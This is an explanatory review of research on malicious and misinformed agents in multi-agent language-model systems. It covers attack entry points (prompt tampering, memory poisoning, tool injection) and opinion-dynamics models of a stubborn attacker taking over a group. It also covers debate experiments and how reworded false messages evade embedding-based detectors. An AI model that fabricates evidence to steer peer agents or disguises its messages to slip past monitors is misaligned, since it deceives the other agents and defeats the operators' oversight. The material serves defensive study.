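# Malicious agents in multi-agent LLM systems: how misinformation spreads and how far text embeddings can expose its source

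## How groups of language-model agents work and where a malicious agent enters

A multi-agent system is a group of language-model agents that exchange messages to produce a joint result. Developers use such systems to write software, to answer hard questions by debate, and to split a decision such as hiring among several assistants. Each agent treats the others' messages as evidence, so one agent that pushes a false claim can change what the rest conclude. Many proposed defences convert each message into a list of numbers, called a text embedding, and cut off agents whose messages have embeddings far from the rest. How well this works depends on how false claims spread through the group and whether the messages carrying them look unusual.

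### Agents, graphs and rounds

A language model on its own continues a text, and an agent is a model with added components. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as having four parts: the underlying model, a role assigned by a written prompt, a memory of earlier exchanges and outside knowledge, and tools such as a web search engine. The added components can be simple. In the debates in *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), three agents with different expert personas shared one base model, and each could recall messages from at most two turns back.

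The communication graph, or topology, shows which agents read which. An arrow from agent 4 to agent 1 means that agent 1 receives what agent 4 writes. In a chain, each agent is linked only to its neighbours in line, and a circle is a chain with its two ends joined. In a star, the outer agents communicate only through a hub. In a complete graph, every agent reads every other. Four agents with two-way links have six arrows in a chain or a star and twelve in a complete graph. *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of how private information leaks between agents, tests these four topologies, as well as a tree and a star whose outer agents also form a ring, so they can communicate without going through the hub.

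Agents exchange messages in rounds. In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026), an agent's message depends on the question, its own prompt and its neighbours' messages from the previous round. Wang and colleagues instead let agents take turns within a round, so a later agent reads what an earlier one has just written, and a false claim can cross several links in one round. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) covers both cases with a schedule that lists which agents write in each round. In its example of a hiring pipeline, a résumé screener writes once, then an HR assistant and a hiring manager alternate, and the manager's last message is the decision.

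### How a group arrives at one answer

Under a simple majority vote, each agent gives an answer and the one with the most votes wins. Under consensus, the agents keep talking until enough of them agree. Kaesberg and colleagues test thresholds of more than 50 per cent, more than 66 per cent, and unanimity. A system can also use the output of one designated agent, often the last to speak.

In practice, consensus tends to work like the last-speaker rule, so a malicious agent that speaks last writes the group's answer itself. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a consensus procedure that ends by instructing the last agent to solve the task from the latest messages. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) takes the consensus answer to be whatever the last speaker holds at the final turn.

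Voting prevents any single agent from making the final decision, but it can take longer than consensus. In experiments by Kaesberg and colleagues, agents took 3.38 rounds on average to decide by vote (they began voting only after the third turn) and 1.42 by consensus, so a false claim had more rounds in which to spread under voting. A tie in these debates leads to another round of discussion and another vote. Becker and colleagues stop after five turns and count a debate that is still tied as wrong.

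Suppose four agents on a complete graph must answer the question "Which planet has the shortest day?", choosing from Earth, Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn. The correct answer is Jupiter, whose day lasts just under ten hours. Agent 4 is malicious, and its goal is to get the group to answer Saturn.

In round 1 the agents answer without having read each other's messages. Agents 1 and 2 answer Jupiter. Agent 3 makes a mistake on its own and answers Neptune. Agent 4 answers Saturn and makes up a claim that a spacecraft has remeasured Saturn's day at nine and a half hours. In round 2 each agent reads the other three messages. Agent 2 accepts the new measurement, switches to Saturn and repeats the claim in its own words. The others keep their answers.

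| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | What it is after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter | Jupiter | Benign and correct |
| 2 | Jupiter | Saturn | Benign but misled |
| 3 | Neptune | Neptune | Benign, honest mistake |
| 4 | Saturn | Saturn | Malicious |

A vote after round 1 gives Jupiter two votes and Neptune and Saturn one each. After round 2, Saturn wins with two votes, although only one agent has changed its answer. Under a consensus rule that requires more than half the votes, there is no winner after round 2, so the group goes to a third round, where agent 1 will read the spacecraft claim from two agents, one of them benign. If the last speaker decides, the answer is Saturn when agent 2 or 4 speaks last and Jupiter when agent 1 does. The graph also affects which agents read the claim and when. On a chain in the order 1-2-3-4, only agent 3 would have read agent 4's claim in round 2,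 and agent 2 would have read it later only if agent 3 passed it on.

### Where the attacker gets in

Studies of these attacks usually name three entry points, and *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three as Wang and colleagues. An attacker can tamper with an agent's prompt, the text that sets its role or task. An attacker can also plant false records in the agent's memory or in a database it consults, or attack through a tool, for example through a web page that a search returns. Some researchers also study attackers who alter messages in transit between agents.

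Security practitioners list similar risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announces a ranking from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance. The ranking includes memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures. The announcement gives a named incident for memory poisoning but none for insecure communication or cascading failures, the two risks closest to this report's subject, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen in deployed groups.

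Most tests of detectors start with some agents already compromised. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, these agents run on an adversarial prompt that targets a chosen wrong answer, while benign agents keep their ordinary task prompt. The defender must identify the compromised agents and limit the damage, for instance by pruning, which means withholding a flagged message or cutting a flagged agent's outgoing links. This threat model is a deliberate worst case and leaves open how likely a compromise is. For tighter control, Chataigner and colleagues overwrite selected responses with fixed text, because a language model prompted to attack may phrase its attack differently from one run to the next.

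An attacker may introduce a false claim or a harmful instruction, and the two require different defences. A harmful instruction is meant to make an agent do something outside its task, such as sending private data to a stranger. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to "instruction boundary collapse", a failure to separate commands from material that an agent should only process. A false claim can work without this failure. Agent 2 followed its prompt when it read its peers' evidence and revised its answer. A filter for stray commands would miss agent 4's message, which contains none. Detecting the message requires a check against the facts or some other sign that the sender is unreliable.

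Experiments often report false claims and harmful instructions under one heading. Wang and colleagues spread false claims about commonsense, general-knowledge and arithmetic questions, but their tool attacks come from InjecAgent, a collection of harmful instructions hidden in tool outputs. A detector's score on harmful instructions is weak evidence of how well it detects false claims.

### Malicious, misled or simply mistaken

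Zhou and colleagues call a misled agent "infected". They count an agent as infected if the attacker does not control it, its first answer was correct, and its answer in a later round is wrong, which a program can check. Agent 2 meets this definition, but agent 3 does not because its first answer was already wrong. The rule is convenient but rough. It would count a benign agent that switched from a correct answer to a wrong one through its own reasoning alone, and it would miss agent 3 if agent 4 persuaded it to change its answer from Neptune to Saturn.

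A defence that labels agents only as "benign" or "malicious" has no suitable label for a misled agent such as agent 2. Misled agents keep spreading the attacker's claim after the attacker has stopped. Zhou and colleagues let attackers act in a single round and then compared remedies. After three rounds, attack success was 11 per cent higher under memory attacks and 30 per cent higher under tool attacks when they dealt with only the attackers than when they also dealt with the misled agents.

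Misinformation can spread without an attacker. Becker and colleagues study debates in which every agent follows the protocol and none intends to deceive, but some have read a false passage. They list several ordinary sources of bad information, including document retrieval, web search, fabrication by the model and misreading. A misinformed agent could write the same spacecraft message as agent 4, word for word. The two agents would differ in their prompts and histories, which the message may not reveal. A detector given only the message might therefore identify false or odd text, but it is much less likely to establish malice.

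### Embeddings and cosine distance

A text embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a separate and fairly small model computes from a text. Training arranges these lists so that texts of similar meaning and style point in similar directions. Cosine distance measures how far two directions differ:

distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 0 when a and b point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular.

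Suppose embeddings had only two entries, and the round-1 messages of agents 1, 2 and 4 were (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5. For agents 1 and 2, the sum of products is 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Agent 4's distance is 1 − 15/25 = 0.40 from agent 1 and 1 − 20/25 = 0.20 from agent 2. The average distance from the other two is therefore 0.30 for agent 4, 0.22 for agent 1 and 0.12 for agent 2. A rule that flags the most distant message would pick agent 4.

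The rule works here because agent 4's message is worded differently. If agent 4 reworded it so that its embedding moved to (4, 3), the distance to agent 2's embedding would fall to zero, but the answer could still be Saturn. Zhang and colleagues built their tests around such near-benign messages, which give a false answer but have embeddings close to those of benign messages.

### Scoring a detector

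An embedding-based detector gives each agent or message a suspicion score computed from the embeddings, then flags those that score above a cut-off. Some papers reverse the scale and flag low scores instead. Two measures describe how well the detector performs.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious case scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one. For example, if two malicious agents score 0.9 and 0.4 and three benign agents score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the malicious agent scores higher in five of the six malicious-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

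The false-positive rate is the share of benign agents or messages that the detector flags, and it depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.7, the detector above catches one of the two malicious agents and flags no benign ones. With a cut-off of 0.35, it catches both but also flags the benign agent that scored 0.6, so its false-positive rate is one in three. An AUROC does not show which cut-off an operator would choose.

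Even a modest false-positive rate can do harm, because benign agents usually outnumber malicious ones. In a group of twenty with one attacker, a detector with a 10 per cent false-positive rate flags about two benign agents per round, so most of its flags are wrong even if it always catches the attacker. Pruning the wrongly flagged agents removes their correct answers from the discussion.

### Two meanings of attack success rate

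Attack success rate, the most common headline measure in this literature, has no fixed definition. Wang and colleagues define it as the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly, so it includes honest mistakes. In their test of GPT-4o-mini agents answering commonsense questions in a chain, the rate was 29.06 per cent at round 0, when the agents gave their starting answers, and 45.93 per cent after three undefended rounds, so only about 17 points arose during the discussion. For GPT-4o on arithmetic problems, also in an undefended chain, the rate fell from 14.16 to 10.83 per cent under attack, presumably because discussion corrected more honest errors than the attackers caused.

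Zhang and colleagues instead define their rate as the share of questions on which the group's final decision matches the attacker's target. Other wrong answers do not count toward it.

The two measures give different results for the planets example. Excluding the attacker, one benign agent in three is wrong after round 1 and two in three after round 2, with agent 3's unprompted error accounting for half of the second figure. (Wang and colleagues do not say whether their definition counts attackers, but they report rates of exactly zero at round 0 for groups of 20, 35 and 50 agents, which suggests it does not.) By the group-decision measure, the attack's success rate under majority vote rises from 0 to 100 per cent between the two rounds. No formula converts one measure into the other. On two-option questions, the majority vote is always right if 40 per cent of voters are wrong on each question,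 and always wrong if 60 per cent are.

Chataigner and colleagues separate the effect of an injected message from honest mistakes by running each case twice, once with the message and once without, and counting the decisions that differ. An agent that makes the same mistake in both runs adds nothing to the count. The count also includes changes that leave overall accuracy the same. If ten answers in a hundred flip from right to wrong and ten flip from wrong to right, accuracy is unchanged even though twenty decisions differ. Because language models vary somewhat between runs even under identical conditions, they compare the count with a chance baseline.

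## Mathematical models: when one agent can move the whole group

In the planets example, agent 4 kept repeating its answer and agent 2 gave way. Sociologists modeled this situation with equations long before language models existed. One standard version, the Friedkin-Johnsen model, uses each agent's first opinion, how firmly it holds that opinion, and how much weight it gives to each of the others to predict where the group will settle. The equations, which language-model agents follow only roughly, show how one agent that never changes its opinion can bring the whole group to share it, and what limits that influence.

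### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Write x_i(t) for agent i's opinion in round t, as a number from 0 to 1. In the planets example it could be the probability that agent i gives to Saturn. The update rule is

x_i(t+1) = s_i x_i(0) + (1 − s_i) Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here s_i is agent i's stubbornness, the share of its next opinion that comes from its first one. The trust weight w_ij is the share of agent i's attention that goes to neighbour j, and each agent's trust weights add up to 1. An agent with s = 1 never changes its first opinion. An agent with s = 0 takes the weighted average of its neighbours' opinions, as in the older French-DeGroot model.

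Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added the stubbornness term in 1990. According to *Countering Election Sway* (2025), Friedkin and Bullo consider the Friedkin-Johnsen model the only one of its kind supported by a consistent series of human-subject experiments. Those experiments are a good reason to try the model on language models, but only weak evidence that it will fit them.

### A worked example

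Two benign agents start at 0, so they are certain the attacker's claim is false. The attacker starts at 1 and has s = 1. Each benign agent has s = 0.2 and splits its trust equally between the attacker and the other benign agent.

In round 1 each benign agent moves to 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.4. In round 2 it moves to 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.56. The attacker's opinion is still 1, but the other benign agent's has risen from 0 to 0.4, which raises the average. Round 3 gives 0.62, and the opinions settle at about 0.67.

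The resting point follows from the update rule. At rest, an agent's next opinion equals its current one, and the two benign agents are alike, so both have the same value x. With w for the trust that each gives the attacker,

x = (1 − s)(w × 1 + (1 − w)x)

and solving for x gives

x = (1 − s)w / (s + (1 − s)w)

The numerator is the attacker's pull. The denominator adds the pull of the agent's own first opinion, s.

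| Benign agents | Stubbornness s | Trust in the attacker w | They settle at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Two, more stubborn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Two, not stubborn at all | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two, less trusting of the attacker | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Nine, with equal trust in all neighbours | 0.2 | 1/9 | 0.31 |

When the benign agents have no stubbornness (s = 0), they eventually adopt the attacker's position completely, however little they trust the attacker. Low trust only slows this down. The gap between them and the attacker is multiplied by 1 − w each round, so nine benign agents with equal trust in all neighbours would reach only 0.30 after three rounds. Many debates stop after about three rounds, and for them the speed matters more than the final value.

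The formula does not include the number of benign agents, so a larger group is safer only because each member divides its trust among more neighbours. If nine benign agents each still gave the attacker half their trust, they would settle at 0.67, the same value as two benign agents.

Under this formula, the benign agents end up closer to the attacker's view than to their own when (1 − s)w is greater than s. At s = 0.2 that requires w above 0.25, and at s = 0.5 or more it cannot happen.

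For a group of any shape, *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives the resting point in matrix form:

x(∞) = (I − (I − S)W)⁻¹ S x(0)

S holds the stubbornness values on its diagonal, W holds the trust weights, and I is the identity matrix. The formula applies when every agent is at least slightly stubborn and a path of links leads from each agent to every other. Each final opinion is then a weighted average of the group's first opinions, so no agent can end up more extreme than the most extreme agent was at the start. Experiments can test this prediction.

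### Where the attacker sits

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) worked out the resting points for complete graphs and stars. With the same three agents and s = 0.2, the benign agents on a complete graph settle at 0.67. If the attacker is the hub of a star, the outer agents are connected only to the attacker, so w = 1 and they settle at 0.8. If the attacker is an outer agent, the benign hub settles at 0.59 and the other outer agent at 0.47, because the attacker influences that agent only through the hub.

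Abedini and colleagues prove that this order (hub, complete graph, outer position) holds for any group of three or more if the benign agents are equally open to influence. They also show that, if agents trust all their neighbours equally, the attacker's effect on the average opinion falls towards zero as the group grows, both on the complete graph and from an outer position. The effect does not fall towards zero when the attacker is at the hub, because every outer agent still has only one neighbour.

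Their version of the model has one extra term, the weight an agent gives to its own current opinion, which the worked example sets to zero. If the two benign agents instead gave half of their non-stubborn weight to their current opinion, they would settle at 0.5 rather than 0.67. With s = 0, this extra weight only delays the takeover.

In their theorems, takeover means that the attacker's initial opinion has more than half the weight in the group's average final opinion, with the attacker included in the average. In a group of three with s = 0.2, this happens once w exceeds about 0.083. At that threshold, the benign agents' final opinions are only 0.25, so a majority vote would still reject the claim. In small groups, an attacker can therefore meet the takeover condition with much less influence than it would need to make the group decide wrongly.

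### How well the model fits language-model agents

The attacker in these experiments acts only by sending messages. In idw's press release about the work, *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Samira Abedini gives the example of a provider that sets up its agent to steer a shared decision in the provider's favour.

Abedini and colleagues tested groups of four, six and eight agents, each with one attacker. The agents were connected in complete graphs or in stars with the attacker at the hub or on the outside. The experiments used six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B and the much smaller Ministral-3-14B. The agents answered 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a request. The attacker's prompt gave it a random wrong answer to defend as its own view. Every agent first answered alone, then revised its answer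 over ten rounds.

Each agent reported a probability for every answer option in every round, and these probabilities served as the measure of its opinion. The agents never saw the equations. Afterwards, the researchers chose the stubbornness and trust values that brought the model's curves closest to the reported probabilities. R², the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for (1 is perfect), ranged from 0.851 to 0.982 across the six language models and two question sets. When the researchers fitted the model to rounds 0 to 7 and forecast rounds 8 to 10, R² ranged from 0.766 to 0.968. The fit was weakest for Ministral-3-14B. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) likewise found a good match for DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 agents and a poor one for Mistral Large.

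These scores probably overstate how well the model predicts opinions. Abedini and colleagues note that opinions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast that repeated round 7 might also do well on rounds 8 to 10. Their results table doesn't include this baseline.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, removed this advantage by scoring the model on the changes in opinion between rounds. They had three agents in a ring diagnose diseases from symptom lists over five rounds, with no attacker. The Friedkin-Johnsen model reached an R² of 0.30 to 0.37 on the runs it was fitted to and 0.04 to 0.12 on unseen runs. The task and language models differ from those of Abedini and colleagues, and applying fitted parameters to a new run is a harder test than continuing an old one, but the gap is still large. The model seems much better at tracking current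 opinions than at predicting how they will change next.

The prediction about the attacker's position matched the results better. Abedini and colleagues count a success when a benign agent changes a correct first answer to a wrong final one. They use only questions that all the benign agents answer correctly without an attacker. In groups of six, the average success rate was 65 per cent with the attacker at the hub, 33 per cent on the complete graph and 24 per cent with the attacker on the outside. The order was the same across the language models.

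One stubborn, persuasive agent can take over a group, but in these tests it usually did so only from the hub. The rate also depended heavily on the language model. With a highly stubborn and persuasive attacker and benign agents set to medium on both traits, it averaged 9 per cent across the graphs for GPT-OSS-120B and 49 per cent for Ministral-3-14B.

### Three protective factors and their costs

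Adding benign agents reduces the attacker's share of attention. Going from four agents to eight generally lowered attack success, though the effect was smallest when the attacker was the hub. A larger group also requires more computation. Four agents on a complete graph have 12 one-way links and eight have 56, and each link carries a message that an agent must read every round.

Abedini and colleagues also suggest making benign agents more stubborn through stricter prompts, verified databases, and instructions to examine a peer's claim before accepting it. In their tests, prompts that made benign agents more stubborn and more persuasive generally reduced attack success, with the most consistent gains from persuasiveness. Ministral-3-14B barely improved, which they attribute to a small model's difficulty in keeping to an assigned character.

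The drawback of stubbornness is that honest agents correct each other less. Suppose there is no attacker, and two benign agents read only each other. One starts at 1, which is wrong, and the other at 0, which is right. With s = 0.2 they settle at 0.56 and 0.44, close to agreement. With s = 0.5 they settle at 0.67 and 0.33, so the mistaken agent stays more confident in its mistake.

The last option is to reduce trust in the attacker, as in the row of the table where w falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The benign agents can still persuade one another, but someone has to know which agent to distrust. Abedini and colleagues adjust trust according to each agent's record on questions with known answers, but an attacker can game this by behaving well at first.

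### Opinions as numbers

The model assumes that neighbours read an agent's opinion exactly, but language-model agents read each other's prose. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) compared the opinion an agent was supposed to express with the one its text conveyed, and all the models tested distorted it. GPT models exaggerated opinions in both directions, Llama shifted them all downwards, and Claude amplified negative ones. Among agents not attached to their first stance, lopsided distortions built up over the rounds into a confident, wrong consensus. Agents that stayed attached to their first stance drifted much less, so stubbornness has a benefit even when there are no attackers.

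Researchers also turn text into numbers in different ways, which may explain some of their disagreements. Abedini and colleagues relied on the agents' own reports, while Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues used sentiment analysis in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026). In the second study, agents usually reached a consensus, but not the one the DeGroot model predicts. The graph influenced how fast they agreed. The opinion they settled on depended mainly on the topic and the language model's biases, and hardly at all on their initial opinions.

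That last finding is hard to reconcile with a model in which first opinions determine everything. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested the Friedkin-Johnsen model on groups of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control. The model predicted no better than plain averaging, and the fitted weight on an agent's first opinion never exceeded 0.04. Adding a pull towards one fixed opinion, shared by all agents running on the same language model, cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88 per cent. Probine and colleagues warn that this added term may also reflect effects of the prompts and of their opinion measure, which used text embeddings.

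The way agents got their starting positions may reconcile this with the good fit that Abedini and colleagues report. Probine and colleagues assigned each agent a starting stance, which could differ from the model's own leaning. On a quiz question, a benign agent's first answer mostly reflects its model's leaning, so a pull towards one looks like a pull towards the other. Pokharel and Dantu found something similar when they gave each agent a hidden resting opinion. For gpt-oss-20b, this opinion lay close to the first answer, and the simpler mathematical models predicted unseen runs better. For Llama-3.1-70B, it lay far from the first answer, and including the hidden opinion raised R² on unseen runs from about 0.05 to 0.44. They tested only three language models on one task, and the hidden opinion clearly improved predictions only for Llama.

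### Fixed trust weights

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, trust depends on who is speaking, not on what they say. Dhayalkar (2026) tested this in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* on eight open language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each of the 73,080 trials gave an agent a stated belief, showed it a peer's belief, and read its revised belief from the language model's token probabilities. Under weighted averaging, the new belief must lie between the two old ones, but 22 to 68 per cent of updates fell outside that range, depending on the language model. Some of this was drift that occurs without any peer. When the two beliefs were well apart, 5 to 24 per cent of updates moved away from the peer's belief, as if the trust weight were negative, which the Friedkin-Johnsen model does not allow.

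Dhayalkar also tested the effect of wording in simulations built from these measurements, keeping the graph and the starting beliefs the same and changing only the phrasing of the messages. Small differences in phrasing added up over many rounds, and the average final belief for Qwen2.5-3B was 0.30 with assertive messages and 0.61 with hedged ones.

He also simulated 10,000 agents, up to a tenth of which held a fixed belief of 0.95. These stubborn agents shifted the average by at most 0.15. They mostly prevented agreement. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100 per cent to zero. These results cast doubt on the idea that persistence alone wins over a group. Dhayalkar's stubborn agents stated their belief in a stock phrase, while the attackers in Abedini and colleagues' study argued and rebutted. The comparison suggests that an attacker needs arguments as well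 as persistence, at least against small models, although no experiment has yet varied the two separately across both settings.

Dhayalkar concludes that the choice of graph hardly matters. In his groups of twelve real agents, it changed the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while the choice of language model changed it by up to 0.82. Those groups had no attacker, so the result is not evidence against the danger of a malicious hub.

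### No checking against evidence

The equations don't represent which agents are right, so the numbers in the worked example would be the same if the stubborn agent were right and the two benign agents were wrong.

Language models know some facts, and in Dhayalkar's measurements this affected what they came to believe. Llama-3.1-8B's belief rose by 0.19 on average in exchanges about true claims and fell by 0.09 in exchanges about common falsehoods, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory. Twelve Llama agents ended their discussions of false claims at an average belief of 0.14. Other groups came to believe the false claims even without an attacker. Twelve Qwen2.5-7B agents ended at 0.73 and twelve Gemma-3-4B agents at 0.79. Larger models may behave differently.

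An agent that looked up the length of Saturn's day could reject the spacecraft story no matter how much it trusted agent 4. The closest equivalent in the Friedkin-Johnsen model is a high s, which makes an agent resist a true correction as firmly as a false claim.

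## Debate experiments: what a false claim does to a small group

Debate experiments take into account what language models know about a question, which the opinion model leaves out. A few agents discuss a question with a known answer, at least one of them starts from a false claim, and the researchers count how often the group gets the answer wrong. A bad member can harm the group by persuading other agents, which then go on repeating the claim. If it persuades nobody, it creates no misled agents to repeat the claim, but the group still loses a vote for the correct answer.

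### The first experiments, in 2024

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran debates among three agents, one of which was an adversary with a wrong answer to defend. The agents first answered alone, then read each other's answers and revised their own in two further rounds. A reminder after each round kept the adversary to its answer. The group, including the adversary, decided by majority vote. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law.

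With GPT-3.5 agents, the accuracy of the vote fell by 20 to 30 percentage points between the first round and the last, depending on the question set. Three small open models lost 9 to 25 points. GPT-4o agents were much less affected. Their accuracy changed by between −6 and +9 points, and they agreed with the adversary less at the end than at the start. The adversary voted in both the first and last rounds, so its own wrong vote can't explain the losses, and the other agents must have changed their answers.

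Agents that had switched to the wrong answer stayed with it, even in debates of up to nine rounds. Larger groups, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still dropped by a similar proportion from round to round. The attack became stronger when the adversary wrote several arguments and a second model picked the most convincing one. GPT-4o's result on the misconception questions then went from a gain of 2.6 points to a loss of 5.

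Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, studied an attacker that is harder to spot. They altered the model behind one agent so that it treated a false claim as true, for example that a certain baseball player plays football. This agent joined four benign agents in a chat room, and its prompt was as harmless as theirs. After three rounds, 22 to 51 per cent of the benign agents' answers repeated the false claim, depending on the model and the question set. When asked without any context, the same models gave the false answer at most about 5 per cent of the time.

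Invented evidence made some models much more likely to accept false answers. Vicuna 7B, questioned alone, accepted 48 per cent of false answers when the prompt only stated them and 87 per cent when it also gave invented evidence for them. Gemma 7B accepted about 96 per cent with or without the evidence.

The false facts also outlasted the conversation. Some benign agents saved the chat and later searched it when answering questions. They gave the false answer in 19 to 51 per cent of cases, even though the altered agent was no longer present. Adoption was lower in larger groups. Among Vicuna agents, it fell from 46 per cent with one benign agent to 42 per cent with four and 29 per cent with nine.

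The other agents also influenced the altered Vicuna agent, which gave the false answer 99 per cent of the time when alone but only 63 per cent after the chat. An agent that holds a false belief can be persuaded to change its answer, whereas the adversary in the debates of Amayuelas and colleagues was instructed not to change its own.

### What a false passage does to a single agent

Becker and colleagues studied sincerely wrong agents in debates without an attacker. They call an agent "misinformed" if it has read a false passage, whether or not it accepts the claim, and "uninformed" if it has not.

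MINT is a collection of 1,142 questions with nine misleading passages for each. Llama-3.3-70B wrote one false fact per question and then rewrote it in eight styles, including rumour, satire and conspiracy theory. The questions come from three older test sets. In WinoGrande, an agent fills a gap in a sentence with one of two candidates. In ETHICS, it judges whether most people would find an action ethical. Complex Web Questions (CWQ) contains factual questions that take more than one step to answer.

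The passages can be so indirect that they don't name a wrong answer. One CWQ question asks which neighbour of Vietnam has the calling code 855 (Cambodia). The false fact for this question is that the country with code 856 runs a long-standing cultural exchange with Vietnam, which confuses travellers about dialling codes.

Before any debate, Becker and colleagues gave the passages to single agents using three open-weight models: Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. A false passage about the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Filler and passages on other subjects, whether true or false, changed accuracy by at most 6 points, apart from one 19-point drop for GLM-4.7-Flash on ETHICS, so the extra text alone does not explain the losses. A true passage that supported the right answer raised accuracy. The style of the false passage made little difference, so the debates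 used the plain false fact.

The debates used only some of the plain false facts. Two language models judged whether each passage contradicted the right answer and supported a wrong one, and the debates included only questions whose passage did both. This left 98 of 381 questions in CWQ and 114 of 379 in ETHICS. WinoGrande's sentences describe made-up situations that a passage can hardly contradict, so its passages only had to support the wrong answer, and 183 of 382 passed.

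This filter selects especially misleading passages. On ETHICS, the verified passages lowered single agents' scores by 57 to 81 points, and the others lowered them by 14 to 27. On WinoGrande, the drops were 29 to 48 points for verified passages and 6 to 12 for the others, and on CWQ the gap was smaller. The debate results below therefore describe false claims already known to mislead models, and a typical bad search result would probably do less harm. Two of the three test models also served as the judges, which could have biased the selection, but the models ranked the same in susceptibility when each was tested on passages that only the other judge had approved.

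### Three voters who never talk

Suppose three agents answer a two-option question independently and the majority wins. An uninformed agent is right 80 per cent of the time and a misinformed one 40 per cent.

With no misinformed agents, the majority is right if all three agents are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), a total probability of 90 per cent. With one misinformed agent, the majority is right if both uninformed agents are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or if only one of them is and the misinformed agent is also right (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.128), a total of 77 per cent. The same method gives 54 per cent with two misinformed agents and 35 per cent with three.

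The false passage lowered its reader's accuracy by 40 points but the group's by only 13. The group's drop was smaller because two good votes diluted the bad one, not because any agent resisted the claim or corrected another. If the three agents had talked before voting, it would have been easy to credit the discussion for the smaller drop.

Becker and colleagues guard against that mistake by pairing every debate with a silent vote, in which three copies of the same model answer separately and the majority answer counts. The number of copies that read the passage is the same as in the debate. The table compares the calculated figures with the team's results for GPT-OSS-120B on WinoGrande, as percentages of questions the group answered correctly.

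| Misinformed agents | Calculated, independent voters | GPT-OSS-120B, silent vote | GPT-OSS-120B, debate and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6 | 81.4 | 85.2 |
| One | 76.8 | 80.3 | 74.5 |
| Two | 54.4 | 47.0 | 59.0 |
| Three | 35.2 | 38.3 | 48.1 |

A lone GPT-OSS-120B agent answered 83 per cent of these questions correctly without the passage and 39 per cent with it, close to the example's 80 and 40. The silent vote without misinformation still fell well short of the calculated 90 per cent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of them make.

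In the row with one misinformed agent, the debating group withstands the passage better than a lone agent but worse than agents that vote without debating. The passage lowers the lone agent's score by 44 points, the debating group's by 11, and the non-debating voters' by 1.

### What discussion adds

Across the three models and three question sets, debate with one misinformed agent was never significantly more accurate than a silent vote. On ETHICS, debate that ended in a vote was 7 to 12 points less accurate for the three models, but only the 12-point loss, for GPT-OSS-120B, remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the last speaker's answer decided instead, the losses were 15 to 20 points, and all three remain significant. Unlike a silent vote, debate gave the misinformed agent a chance to persuade another agent.

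With two or three misinformed agents, debate instead beat the silent vote, by up to 24 points when a vote decided the answer and up to 29 when the last speaker did. Llama-3.3 gained less consistently than the other two models, and on WinoGrande its debates stayed about 7 points below the silent vote.

This gain is harder to interpret. It appears even when all three agents have read the passage, so correction can't come only from an agent that hasn't read it. Reading another agent's reasoning may lead an agent to reconsider its own. However, the debating agents received the passage inside their role description, while the silent voters received it alongside the question, which may account for part of the gap. The recovery was also incomplete, because under voting, debates in which all three agents had read the passage finished 16 to 45 points below a single agent that hadn't.

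Without misinformation, debate and silent voting were about equally accurate. A debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question (a token is a word or part of a word), while a silent vote used 900 to 4,800. On these tasks, debate was worth the extra tokens only when most of the group had bad information.

Correct information spread better than false information on WinoGrande. One agent with a true and helpful passage produced 48 to 81 per cent of the gain that three such agents produced, while one misinformed agent caused only 25 to 28 per cent of the loss that three caused. The difference was smaller on CWQ, where it disappeared for GLM-4.7.

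### Why the false answer spreads

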